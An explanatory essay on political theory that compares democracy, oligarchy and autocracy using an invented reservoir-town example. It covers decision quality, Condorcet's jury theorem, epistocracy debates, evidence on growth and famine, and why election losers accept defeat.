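# Democracy, Oligarchy and Autocracy: How to Judge a System of Government Beyond the Quality of Its Decisions

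## What is judged when we judge how a group decides?

A polity is a group of people with a standing way of making decisions that bind all of them. States are the usual example, but a town or a trade union also counts. Political theorists have long sorted polities by how many people rule: the many in a democracy, a few in an oligarchy, one person in an autocracy. Much of the argument over which is best concerns competence. Plato, for example, held that ruling takes wisdom most people lack, so the wise should rule. But people want other things from a government besides competent decisions, and a small invented case shows what they are.

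A town of five thousand needs a reservoir. Everyone accepts the engineers' survey of three valleys, which found that the upper valley holds the most water, costs the least to dam, and has eleven farms on its floor. Suppose a mayor who holds the post for life picks the upper valley. Now suppose instead that a council of six rich families picks it, or that the whole town votes for it by 1,900 to 1,300. The dam, the water and the flooded farms are the same in all three cases. So is decision quality, meaning how good a decision is by a standard that does not depend on how anyone made it. Does it still matter how the town decided?

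How the decision is made may affect whether the farmers leave. They might pack up after a vote in which they argued their case and lost, but barricade the road after a decree. They might also barricade it either way; which they would do is a question of fact. Buy-in is the willingness of people bound by a decision to accept and comply with it, and losers' consent is buy-in among those who wanted a different decision.

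A shopkeeper who favoured the upper valley all along might still ask why six families got to choose the site and everyone else did not. This complaint is about fairness, meaning whether a system of government's way of deciding treats the people it binds as equals, whatever it decides.

Two further differences between systems are hard to see in a single decision, because they concern how a system behaves over many decisions and under many different rulers. The first is broad consideration, which is how widely a system takes account of the interests its decisions affect. The second is how well a system prevents self-serving rule, which is the use of public power for the rulers' own gain, whether or not the law forbids it. Suppose the mayor chose the upper valley because the mayor's cousin owns the firm that will build the dam, and the site happened to suit the town too. Or suppose the council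 never thought about the people who fish the river below the dam, and the site happened to suit them as well. Next year's decision, about a tax or a school, may not turn out so well.

### How many rule, and for whom

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* gives a deliberately loose definition of democracy as a method of making group decisions in which the participants are in some way equal at an essential stage. They may be equal only in having one vote each, or also in the debate and bargaining before the vote. In a state, democracy usually means electing and removing rulers. Beckman (2021), in *Democracy*, gives the stricter conditions that political scientists use for an electoral democracy: free, fair and frequent elections, freedom of expression, more than one source of information, the right to form independent organisations, and inclusive citizenship. Neither definition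 implies that democracy is good, and Beckman says its value is a matter for argument.

Oligarchy is rule by a small group that the rest cannot remove by regular, peaceful means. Autocracy is rule by one person, or by a leadership one person dominates, whom the ruled cannot remove by vote. Because both definitions depend on whether the ruled can remove their rulers, a mayor for life is an autocrat even if the town adores the mayor and once held an election to choose them. Voting alone does not make a democracy either, because, as Beckman points out, a democratic procedure is defined by whom it includes. The six families could settle everything by majority vote among themselves and remain an oligarchy.

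The best-known classification of governments, from Aristotle's *Politics*, sorts them by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common interest or their own.

| Who rules | For the common interest | For the rulers' own interest |
|---|---|---|
| One | Kingship | Tyranny |
| A few | Aristocracy | Oligarchy |
| Many | Constitutional government | Democracy |

Aristotle classed democracy as a bad form of government because he used the word for rule by the poor in their own interest. Classifying governments by the number of rulers was hard to apply to a city ruled by a rich majority, or by a few poor men who were stronger than the rest. He concluded that the real difference between oligarchy and democracy is wealth and poverty, and that number is incidental, since oligarchs are few only because the rich happen to be few everywhere.

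The test of interest is already a criterion other than number. It combines two concerns from the reservoir case, whether rulers serve themselves and whether they attend to everyone else. But it is an incomplete way to compare systems, because a king and a tyrant may hold identical powers and differ only in their aims. The label can therefore change when an heir takes over or the old king turns greedy. Someone choosing a system needs to know how rulers of ordinary virtue will behave under it. Aristotle observed that when citizens expected to take turns in office, each looked after the others' interests and then had others look after his, but once office brought in money, men wanted to hold it permanently.

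Aristotle also discussed buy-in. He argued that good government requires both good laws and actual obedience to them. He thought a state that shuts many poor men out of office will be "full of enemies". His remedy was to give them a limited share in power, as the Athenian lawgiver Solon had done. Solon let the poor elect officials and call them to account, but not hold office individually.

That remedy is a mixture, as are most real governments. Aristotle described constitutional government as a fusion of oligarchy and democracy, and considered the fusion complete when people could call the same state by either name. Sparta was his example. Some called it a democracy because rich and poor boys had the same schooling, rich and poor men ate the same food, and the people elected the senators. Others called it an oligarchy because a few men held the power to impose death or banishment, and because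 Sparta filled all its offices by election rather than by lot. Greeks of the time considered lotteries democratic and elections oligarchic. Modern states have different mixtures. Elected parliaments sit beside appointed judges and central bankers, and some autocrats hold elections that they make sure of winning. We call a government a democracy, an oligarchy or an autocracy according to which element is strongest.

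### Results, and the way of deciding itself

In an instrumental argument, a system's value depends only on its results, which include more than the quality of its decisions. Voting might also leave people calmer, for example, or make them better at weighing one another's claims. In a non-instrumental argument, the way of deciding is valuable in itself, for instance because a vote gives each person an equal say.

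*Democracy's Value* (Ziliotti, 2019) draws finer distinctions, using everyday examples. A fence around a house is valuable because it keeps the family safe. A friend is valuable for the friend's own sake. A party's flag is valuable because it stands for something people value, and an aeroplane's wing because it is part of something valuable. One thing can have several of these kinds of value, and a town vote might have all of them. It might be a means to good sites, a public sign that the townspeople count as equals, and part of living together as equals.

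Some philosophers reject everything on this list except the fence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Arneson argues that because political power is power of some people over others, only protecting the interests or rights of the people subject to it can justify it. A distribution of power can therefore be judged only by its outcomes. On this view, if the mayor, the council and the vote would always bring about the same results in every respect, there would be no reason to prefer one to another. The other side replies that the shopkeeper would still have a complaint. The political theorist Jack Knight, whom Ziliotti quotes, doubts that either side can persuade the other, since their debates run "on separate tracks".

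Evidence affects the two kinds of argument differently. If it showed that mayors for life do better over the long run, counting all results, the instrumental case for democracy would become a case for mayors for life. A non-instrumental case can survive a bad record, but its defenders must then explain how much bad government an equal say is worth. Some arguments are harder to classify. John Stuart Mill praised participation as a school of public spirit, which Beckman classes as an instrumental reason, though an awkward one because it does not appeal to how well democracy performs.

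### A good system and a duty to obey it

Even if a vote is the best way for the town to decide, it takes a further argument to show that a farmer in the upper valley has a duty to leave. Justifying a system means showing that the balance of reasons favours it over the alternatives. Political authority is a right to rule that gives the ruled a duty to obey. So a person can consistently accept that democracy is the best system and deny that anyone must obey it.

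The philosopher Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, uses the example of a business to explain why a justified state may still lack the right to command someone. A firm may be efficient and generous, and the world may be better for having it, but that does not give it the right to enrol someone as a customer and send a bill. Only dealings between the firm and that person could do so. Simmons, following John Locke, thinks that a state's virtues may likewise justify it, but that its right to command a particular person has to come from that person's free and informed consent.

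Immanuel Kant took the opposite view, that the argument justifying the state also binds its subjects. He argued that people cannot securely enjoy their rights outside a state, so everyone has an obligation to enter one and accept its laws. Simmons objects that it is unclear why someone who respects their neighbours' rights injures them merely by declining to join, or why a duty to join some state should be a duty to obey a particular one.

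The business comparison fits a reservoir less well, though, because a firm can leave unwilling customers alone, while a dam cannot go around one farm on the valley floor. Simmons accepts that, on the Lockean view, an institution that cannot survive without forcing the unwilling to take part has no right to force them. That is hard to accept, which explains much of the appeal of Kant's side. We can still make a lot of progress in comparing systems without settling this dispute, because both sides agree that it makes sense to ask which system the reasons favour.

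Buy-in, by contrast, is a fact about people's attitudes and conduct, which a survey or a count of unpaid taxes could help to measure. It is easily confused with a moral right to rule because "legitimacy" can mean either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that for the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when its people believe in it, whether out of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Simmons objects that on this account a state could manufacture its own right to rule by indoctrination. If the mayor had run the town's only newspaper for thirty years, the farmers might leave their land gladly, sure that the mayor is never wrong. Their buy-in would be complete, but we could not infer from it whether the mayor had a right to move them. Conversely, a government with every right to rule may face subjects who refuse to cooperate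 because they have been lied to about it.

Buy-in is still worth having, because a town does not need to send police to enforce a decision when the losing side complies. But buy-in is weaker evidence in a system's favour where the rulers control what people hear, which matters for any comparison that uses opinion polls from autocracies.

### Counting a benefit once

Some criteria matter both for themselves and for their results, and a list of them can credit a system twice for the same thing. Suppose that before the town votes, the people who fish below the dam speak at a public meeting, and the plan then requires the dam to release water in dry months. Someone scoring the three procedures counts that requirement twice, giving the vote one point for decision quality, because the plan is better, and another for broad consideration, because the plan now serves the fishers.

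Analysts who advise governments on choosing between projects often meet this problem. The British manual *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that effects counted twice will get more weight than they deserve, and it offers a test. A drug company is comparing two compounds that will cost and earn the same and differ only in that one meets a greater medical need. If the company prefers that one, it values medical need apart from the money, and medical need belongs on the list separately. The same test works for the town. Suppose two procedures produce the same plan, with the same release of water and the same effects on everything else, but in one the fishers had a hearing and in the other an engineer guessed what they needed. Anyone who still prefers the hearing values being heard for its own sake and can give it a separate point, while anyone who is indifferent valued the hearing only as a means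 to a better plan, which has already been counted.

A related rule in the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) is to list goals and leave out the ways of achieving them. That is a reason to keep elections, courts and a free press off the list of criteria, since they are largely means. Counting both these institutions and what they achieve would make a system look better than it is.

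Criteria can be separate even if they rise and fall together. British official advice on this point conflicts. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* says that performance on one criterion should not directly influence performance on another. That is too strict for judging governments. Fairness causes buy-in if it makes losers readier to comply, but a person may want fairness even where it wins no compliance. The drug company's test works better in such cases, though its answer depends on the values of whoever applies it, as the manual concedes. Arneson would strike fairness off the list because he would be indifferent between a fair and an unfair procedure with identical results, while the shopkeeper would keep it.

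## Do one ruler or a few decide better than the many?

The oldest complaint about democracy is that it makes bad decisions. If governing takes knowledge and a few people have far more of it than everyone else, sharing power equally wastes that knowledge, even if it is fair or popular. The complaint holds only if a society can find the people who know most and those people, once in power, decide better than a crowd would.

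### Rule by those who know

In Book VI of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates compare a city to a ship. The captain, who stands for the people, is taller and stronger than the crew but a little deaf and short-sighted, and he knows little about navigation. The sailors quarrel over who should steer, though none of them has learned how, and they are ready to cut to pieces anyone who says that steering can be taught. They drug the captain, take the ship and feast on the stores. They praise whoever helps them get control as a fine pilot and dismiss the one person who has studied the seasons, the stars and the winds as a star-gazer.

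Plato claims that governing is a skill, and that people who lack a skill they need should go to someone who has it, as the sick go to a doctor. He also claims that winning power takes a different skill from using it well. Socrates illustrates this with a man who keeps a huge animal. The keeper learns what soothes and enrages it, calls this knowledge wisdom, and calls whatever the animal likes "good". In the same way, a politician can learn to please an assembly without learning what justice is. Popular rule would therefore tend to pass over skilled rulers even in a city that had plenty of them.

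Comparing the state to a ship is misleading because passengers usually agree on the destination before they board, whereas much of politics is a dispute about where to go. Mross (2024), in *The dream of dictatorship*, reports a representative German survey in which only six in ten eligible voters flatly rejected the statement that dictatorship is the better form of government "under certain circumstances". Mross suspects that people drawn to the idea picture a dictator carrying out the policies they already favour. One imagines closed borders and another imagines drastic action on the climate, and each would be appalled by the other's dictator. Comparing a ruler to a doctor is also awkward, because a patient who loses faith in one doctor can find another, while Plato's subjects cannot dismiss a philosopher who turns out badly. His system therefore depends on choosing and educating rulers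 correctly the first time.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill proposed something much milder. He wanted nearly every adult to vote, apart from people living on poor relief, but he thought it "a totally different proposition" that everyone should have an equal vote. When two business partners disagree, one has to give way, and Mill saw no justice in making it the one who understands the business better. He wanted to give two or more votes to employers, foremen, bankers, members of the professions and university graduates, provided they had done the work successfully for some time, perhaps three years. Others could qualify for extra votes through a voluntary examination, which he insisted be open to the poorest.

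Mill set limits on the scheme. He thought wealth should not earn extra votes, because rising in the world depends much more on accident than on merit. He also thought the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else together, because they would then pass laws for their own benefit, as he feared a majority of manual labourers would. Yet he would have kept the existing rule that let owners of property in several constituencies vote in each of them, until somebody devised a better test of education. Some graduates and business owners in Britain had extra votes until Parliament abolished them in 1948.

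In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher Estlund opposes Mill's scheme but finds it formidable because it combines many viewpoints with greater knowledge. He rejects the simpler claim that the wise should rule because knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the right to rule. A nutritionist, for example, may know what someone should eat and still have no right to force them to eat it.

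Jason Brennan, a philosopher at Georgetown University, makes an argument for epistocracy that avoids this reply. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, Brennan (2011) argues that incompetent people have no right to rule others, which does not require claiming that experts have a right to rule. He asks readers to imagine juries that convict a defendant after ignoring the trial, because of a conspiracy theory, or because the defendant is a Muslim. He argues that enforcing any of these verdicts would be unjust, even if the defendant happened to be guilty, because the jurors exposed someone to a grave risk without taking proper care. Governments also take people's property, liberty and lives by force, and voters choose who runs governments. Brennan concludes that if defendants have a right to a competent jury, citizens have a right to a competent electorate.

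Brennan thinks real electorates often fail this standard, and he finds this unsurprising. One vote almost never changes the result of a national election, so learning about economics or the candidates takes time and brings a voter almost no benefit. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the book that made the argument well known, he sorts citizens into hobbits, who ignore politics, hooligans, who follow it as fans follow a team, and vulcans, who weigh evidence without bias. He places nearly everyone between hobbit and hooligan. His remedy in the earlier paper is an exam that people must pass before they vote. He concedes that it is unjust to fail someone who would have voted well. But he thinks this injustice is about as serious as that of a voting age, which also excludes some competent people, and much less serious than enforcing the verdicts of bad juries.

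The comparison with juries is weakest on scale. A court can question a dozen jurors in a morning, but a voting test would have to cover tens of millions of people, and whoever writes it gains influence over who wins. Brennan acknowledges this danger, writing that he would trust Denmark more than Italy to run such a test, but that Italy needs it more. He also says that nobody knows whether a test would improve results, and proposes trying it first in a single American state, perhaps New Hampshire.

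### Would a test pick better voters?

Brennan's examination might work as designed and still make elections worse. This is the demographic objection, which Estlund raised against Mill. Estlund grants that education makes people better at governing, other things being equal. But he doubts that the educated people in a given society will govern better than everyone else, because they may also differ in ways that do harm. If the people who sought education in some society were more racist than the rest, even after being educated, their racism might cancel out the benefit of their education. He regards this objection as one of the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that states in the American South used to keep black citizens from voting, until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned them.

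The state could correct the sample by choosing, from everyone who passes, a group that matches the population by race, class and sex, and giving that group the extra votes. Estlund replies that the group might still contain too many people with some trait that no census records. For example, highly educated people might, for complicated reasons, be more sexually frustrated than others and therefore govern as puritans. He does not think this is true, but he argues that a reasonable person could suspect some hidden bias, and he holds that political power needs a justification that no reasonable person could reject. Someone who rejects that demanding standard can dismiss the example.

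Ingham and Wiens's *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* makes the objection without the standard. It compares political knowledge to statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have more heart disease than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people at high risk. It would therefore be a mistake to infer from the drug's benefit that the people who take it are healthier than everyone else. Political knowledge could similarly improve people's votes without making them better voters than the ignorant. Suppose, to invent some figures, that knowledge raises anyone's chance of voting for the better candidate by five percentage points, but that the people who acquire it move in affluent circles whose outlook has already lowered their chance from 50 per cent to 42. They will be right 47 per cent of the time, while ignorant people outside those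 circles will be right 50 per cent of the time.

Nobody can check whether this happens without first agreeing which candidates were better, and epistocrats understandably prefer not to rest their case on such agreement. Ingham and Wiens therefore see no reason to expect a tested electorate to choose better than an untested one, though they do not claim that it would choose worse. The same doubt applies to democrats' claims that the ignorant choose well, since people who know little about politics have biases too.

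In reply, Brennan argues that if fewer people from an oppressed group pass, the injustice lies in the oppression, just as medical licensing is not to blame when poverty keeps some people out of medical school. This answers a complaint about fairness but not the statins problem, which is whether the people who pass will choose well.

In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), a post on the blog 200 Proof Liberals, Brennan makes a better point, that democracies already have a skewed electorate. Richer, older and better-placed people vote at higher rates, even where voting is compulsory. He ranks eight systems by how little extra power each gives the advantaged, and two epistocratic designs rank above universal suffrage. In an "enfranchisement lottery", the state draws voters at random and pays them to study before they vote. In "enlightened preference voting", everyone votes and supplies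 information about themselves, and statisticians estimate what the public would have chosen if it had been fully informed. Mill's extra votes rank seventh, and restricting the vote to those who qualify, as Brennan's own examination would, ranks last.

The lottery escapes most of the objection because it selects people at random, though those who finish the course may differ from those who drop out. It is also close to democracy, since everybody has the same chance of a vote. The statistical method is more vulnerable, because statisticians can adjust only for traits they have measured, and Estlund worried about traits they have not. Somebody also has to decide which facts count as political knowledge, and that choice could settle an election.

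### The case for numbers

Aristotle gave an argument for including more people even when some of them know less. Estlund illustrates it with an exam. A team made up of the best student in a class and several others will usually outscore the best student alone, even though the others lower the team's average ability. A council of the wise can therefore often improve its decisions by admitting less wise people. Estlund notes that this does not establish the case for universal suffrage, because the others could join the discussion and then leave the voting to the wise.

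The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to pick the correct option, that each votes for the option they believe is correct, and that the votes are statistically independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's more likely. Under these conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

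A case with three voters shows why. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is right in either case, so its chance is 0.648, already better than any one of them. For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the general formula adds up the chance of every result in which more than half are right:

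P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), for *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. In a large electorate, the majority is very likely to be right if each voter does slightly better than a coin toss, and very likely to be wrong if each does slightly worse.

| Number of voters | Chance the majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | If each is right 49% of the time |
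|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 97.7% | 2.3% |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that if each of 10,000 voters has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority has a 99.97 per cent chance of being right, but by the formula that would take nearly 30,000 voters.

Condorcet's theorem is a serious answer to Plato. A majority vote among about 4,100 people who are each right 51 per cent of the time is as reliable as one expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, and if the voters are right 55 per cent of the time, 163 of them are enough. But the theorem is not an argument for giving everyone a vote, because a larger electorate can decide worse if its average voter is less accurate. The электorate's reliability depends roughly on each voter's edge over a coin toss multiplied by the square root of the number of voters. An electorate of 1,001 people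 who are right 55 per cent of the time has a 99.9 per cent chance of deciding correctly, which is better than 10,001 people at 51 per cent. Making an electorate ten times larger improves its decisions only if the average voter keeps more than about a third of that edge. An epistocrat can therefore accept the theorem and still dispute how often voters are right.

Real voters also don't meet the assumptions. Brennan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who found that Americans' mistakes about economics lean in particular directions, and Andrew Healy, who found that voters punish governments for bad weather. Random mistakes by ignorant voters would cancel out and leave informed voters to decide the result, but mistakes that lean the same way add up and make a large electorate reliably wrong.

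Independence is the hardest assumption to defend. If everyone in the reservoir town relied on one newspaper, and its editor were right 51 per cent of the time, 3,200 votes would be no more reliable than the editor's alone. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that independence and competence are hard to justify together. In the reservoir case, all the voters have heard of the engineers' survey, so their votes are not independent. Their votes may be independent if we treat the survey as given and look only at how individuals differ in reading it. But if the survey happens to be wrong, each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right, and the competence assumption fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a revised theorem that allows for this and is more modest and more believable than Condorcet's. It finds that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups,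 and that how good they can get depends on the quality of the evidence, so education and public debate matter.

Another argument for rule by the many is that they may be better at finding solutions. Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), modelled problem-solving as a search for the highest value among 2,000 points on a ring. Each simulated solver had a few rules for how far ahead to look, and stopped when none of them found a higher value. In a team, when one member got stuck, another with different rules continued from there. A team drawn at random beat a team of the best individual performers, though only by about two points in a hundred. Page explained in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* (2004) that the best solvers tend to think alike, so they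 get stuck in the same places.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to argue that democracy should produce better decisions than rule by experts. She reasons that nobody can tell in advance which ways of thinking the next problem will require, so the safest way to have them all available is to include everybody.

Critics have attacked both the mathematics of Hong and Page's theorem and the way it has been used. The mathematician Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called their arguments "fundamentally flawed". The theorem assumes that whenever the search stalls short of the best solution, some solver in the pool can improve on it. It also assumes a pool so large that a big random team includes every kind of solver, while a team of the best consists of near-copies of one. These assumptions almost guarantee that the random team wins. Samuli Reijula and Jaakko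 Kuorikoski replicated the models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

The result is also hard to apply to politics because voters, unlike the simulated solvers, often disagree about which options are better and do not take turns improving a proposal. The model fits a committee or a citizens' assembly working on an agreed problem much better than it fits a general election.

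In 1927 John Dewey made a simpler argument for the many, which doesn't depend on a theorem. Even if experts know how to solve problems, they need ordinary people to tell them where the problems are. The political theorist María Pía Méndez applied this idea to epistocracy, arguing that a well-informed but homogeneous electorate would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens want. Gibbons (2022) disputes this in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*.

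### Growth and famine

The theoretical arguments are inconclusive because they depend on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how often voters are right. But economists have compared the records of democracies and autocracies on outcomes that nearly everyone wants, most often economic growth.

Simple comparisons of income are a misleading guide to whether democracy makes countries richer. Rich countries are more often democratic, but they may have become rich first. Countries also tend to become democratic after an economic slump, and some recovery would have followed under any government. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), by Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson, tries to deal with both problems. It compares each of 175 countries with its own past between 1960 and 2010, allowing for worldwide changes in each year and for the country's income over the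 preceding years, which captures the slump. It estimates that 25 years after becoming democratic, a country has about 20 per cent higher income per person than it would have had otherwise. The results are similar for changes that came with a regional wave of democratization, which a country's own economy is less likely to have caused. The gain appears to come from more investment, more schooling and better health.

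Twenty per cent over 25 years is less than one percentage point of growth a year, so a good or bad decade can easily hide it. Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang (2023) re-examined the same data by matching each country that changed its system with similar countries that did not. In the years just after a change, they found little gain from becoming a democracy and a clearer loss from falling back into autocracy. Markus Eberhardt (2022) let the effect differ between countries and found a smaller but still positive average. A review of 188 earlier studies by Stefano Colagrossi, Domenico Rossignoli and Mario Maggioni (2020) also found a positive effect, weaker than that of education. None of this work supports the idea that democracy slows growth, but how much it raises growth is less certain.

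Official statistics may also make autocracies' economies look better than they are. Luis Martínez (2022) compared reported growth with the change in light that satellites record at night, which governments have little reason to fake. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, especially where they had stronger reasons to exaggerate. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by as much as 35 per cent, so a true rate of 5 per cent could be reported as 6.75 per cent. If this is right, comparisons that use official figures understate how well democracies do relative to autocracies.

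The economist Amartya Sen claimed that no independent democracy with a fairly free press has ever had a substantial famine. Famines usually threaten a small part of the population, he argued, and a government can prevent them fairly cheaply by paying people to work or handing out food. Rulers do not starve themselves, but elections give them a reason to act, and they learn of shortages from the press. Famine killed between two and three million people in Bengal in 1943, under British rule, and India has had nothing comparable since independence. In China, famine killed tens of millions between 1959 and 1961. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, newspapers were not free to contradict them, and the government went on exporting grain.

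Whether Sen's claim holds without exception depends on how "substantial" and "democracy" are defined. Olivier Rubin (2009) examined three difficult cases for the claim: Bihar in India in 1966, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. All three had elected governments, and people died of hunger in each, though far fewer than in Bengal or China. Sudan is a harder case. It had an elected government in 1988, when a famine killed very large numbers of people in the south, where that government was fighting a civil war. Voters in Khartoum could do little for people the state was treating as enemies.

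Sen has also pointed out how much the claim leaves out. With Jean Drèze, he calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it caused more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused in total. Elections and newspapers seem to work well against sudden disasters that make headlines, but they have worked much less well against children being underfed year after year.

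### Better kings and worse ones

Economic growth appears to depend more on who is in charge in autocracies than in democracies. Averages don't show this difference, but it matters a great deal to anyone choosing a system without knowing who will run it. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) studied leaders who died in office of illness or accident between the Second World War and 2000. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a shift in growth afterwards is evidence that the leader mattered. They found such shifts mainly in autocracies, while changing the leader of a democracy made little detectable difference. The best-known example is China after Mao Zedong's death in 1976, where growth rose sharply once Deng Xiaoping's reforms began.

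An autocracy is therefore more of a gamble, because a ruler nobody can stop can do more good if brilliant and more harm if terrible. Using methods adapted from rating schoolteachers, William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a poor guide to what the leader contributed, particularly in autocracies, where growth varies more for many reasons. Some of the strongmen credited with economic miracles probably just ruled at a lucky time.

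Singapore is the strongest case for rule by a few, and luck is a poor explanation of its success. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, and the country's output per person now exceeds that of the United States. Its life expectancy is among the highest in the world. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister until 1990, chose officials by examination and paid them well, which is about as close as a modern state has come to what Plato and Mill had in mind. Singapore is hard to classify because it holds regular elections without widespread fraud, but the ruling party has drawn the constituencies, restricted protest and the press, and sued opponents for defamation. The party won 87 of 97 seats in 2025. Defenders of rule by the able can fairly say that Singapore's success owes something to leaders who were secure enough to plan for decades. Democrats can answer that those leaders still had to face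 voters every few years, and that most countries can't copy a trading city of six million on one of the world's busiest shipping routes.

China is much larger and has no such elections. Its economy grew by more than 9 per cent a year on average in the four decades after 1978, and nearly 800 million people escaped extreme poverty. Even if official figures overstated growth by 35 per cent, the top of Martínez's range, a reported rate of 9 per cent would mean a true rate of about 6.7 per cent, and the economy would still have grown thirteenfold over forty years. No democracy of comparable size has raised the incomes of the poor as much in the same time.

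But the party that oversaw this growth also oversaw the famine and, from 1966, the Cultural Revolution. If we count China since 1978 as evidence for one-party rule, we have to count China before 1978 as well. China could change course only after Mao Zedong died, whereas voters can remove a bad government at the next election. Mobutu Sese Seko was also an autocrat, and he left Zaire much poorer after ruling it for 32 years. Supporters of autocracy can point to Deng Xiaoping, but they have not described a procedure that would reliably put someone like Deng in power and keep out someone like Mobutu.

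### How much decision quality can settle

On this evidence, democracies do at least as well on average as the alternatives that countries have tried, probably somewhat better on growth, and a good deal better at avoiding catastrophe. Someone who cares only about results, and does not know who the ruler would be, has reason to prefer democracy. Brennan himself writes that the best governments today are all democracies with universal suffrage. He argues that something untried might be better still, and the record cannot refute that, because no modern country has tried a fair version of his examination.

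Growth and famine deaths are useful measures because almost everybody wants more growth and fewer deaths. There is no such agreement about much of what governments decide. In the reservoir town, engineers could measure how much water each valley held, but they could not measure how much water is worth eleven farms. Where people disagree about what they want, nobody can rank the options by quality without first choosing a standard, and that choice is itself a decision for the town.

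The other criteria cannot simply replace the quality of decisions either. Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, argues that even people who value democracy for reasons other than its results must answer the charge that some other system would make far better decisions. That charge is easier to answer if the gap is small or favours democracy, as it seems to for now. A few per cent more national income would hardly persuade the shopkeeper to let six families choose the valley, but preventing a million people from starving might.

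## Do people accept decisions more readily when they had a say?

If the farmers in the upper valley barricade the road, the town has to pay for police, lawyers and delay, and it may never finish the dam. Governments depend on most people not resisting like this. Tax offices audit only a small fraction of returns, and nobody checks whether people do most of what the law requires, so many decisions take effect only because people go along with them. A government without that cooperation can hire more inspectors and punish people more harshly, but that is expensive and makes the country a worse place to live.

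Acceptance matters most when the decision is about who rules. A government that loses an election still commands the army, so it has to choose to leave. The political scientist Adam Przeworski counted 544 changes of power through elections and 577 through coups between 1788 and 2008.

Supporters of democracy have long claimed that people accept decisions more readily when they had a vote. Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in 1835 that consulting the whole people about a law greatly increases its authority. Political scientists tend to explain this by the fact that the losers of one vote can win the next. Psychologists have argued that people mind a bad result less if they had a fair hearing.

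### Losing now and winning later

The economist Friedrich Hayek valued elections partly because they let people settle disputes without violence. "Democracy is the only method of peaceful change that man has yet discovered," he wrote. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes this line with some doubt in *Notes on Democracy*. He suspects that democracy may be the best method but does not think this is self-evident, because there are others. Hereditary monarchies have often passed power peacefully from parent to child. For most of the twentieth century, Mexican presidents from a single ruling party left office on schedule and handed power to successors they had picked. The philosopher Karl Popper made a narrower claim that these examples don't contradict. He argued that democracy lets people remove a government without bloodshed, even if the government would like to stay.

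To explain why a defeated government would leave office, Przeworski's *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* describes a country that chooses its government by tossing a coin. If the coin lands heads, the rulers stay, and if it lands tails, they leave. The toss doesn't show who would govern better, and it can't force anyone to obey. Yet both sides may obey, because the loser will get another toss, and waiting for it may be better than fighting.

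An invented example shows when a party that has lost an election does better to wait for the next one than to attempt a coup. Suppose a term in government is worth 10 points to a party, a term in opposition is worth 4, and a coup has an even chance of success. If the coup succeeds, the party governs from then on, and if it fails, the party's leaders go to prison and get nothing. The coup is therefore worth 5 points a term on average, so a party that thinks only about the present term will prefer it to opposition. But a party that looks two terms ahead, and has an even chance of winning the next election, can expect 4 points now and 7 in the next term. That makes 11, against 10 for the coup, before counting the losses from fighting.

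The losing party will fight, however, if the winners abuse their victory. If they rig the next election, the party can expect only 4 points in each term, and the total of 8 is less than the 10 it can expect from fighting. If they leave elections alone but persecute their opponents, so that opposition is worth only 1 point, the party can expect 6.5 points over the two terms, which is also less than 10. Notes to an interview with Przeworski on the podcast In Pursuit of Development give the same two conditions without the numbers, saying that losers accept an election when defeat is not too painful and they have a reasonable chance of winning later.

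An election also provides information that a coin toss does not. Przeworski argues that counting votes shows each side roughly how many people would fight against it, so a party that has lost by 60 to 40 has reason to expect to lose a fight too. He concedes that this matters less now that wars depend on professional soldiers and expensive weapons. Even so, the count shows the winners how many people they would anger by going too far.

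If Przeworski is right, old democracies depend on the same calculation as new ones. He wrote mainly about new democracies in the 1990s, but Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* applies his argument to the United States, where supporters of a defeated president stormed the Capitol in January 2021. In *The Tragedy of Democratic Politics*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky goes further, arguing that almost nobody supports democracy for its procedures. He thinks people like a political system when it gives them what they want, and that Americans' views on whether the 2020 election would be legitimate depended on who they imagined winning it. He regards this as the strongest argument for democracy, because people who can never win will detest their government, and a government that shuts them out must either repress them or expect them to try to overthrow it. The argument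 should persuade anyone who might not always be on the ruling side, as Pepinsky acknowledges, but it gives no reason to hold elections to a ruler whose secret police can keep him securely in power.

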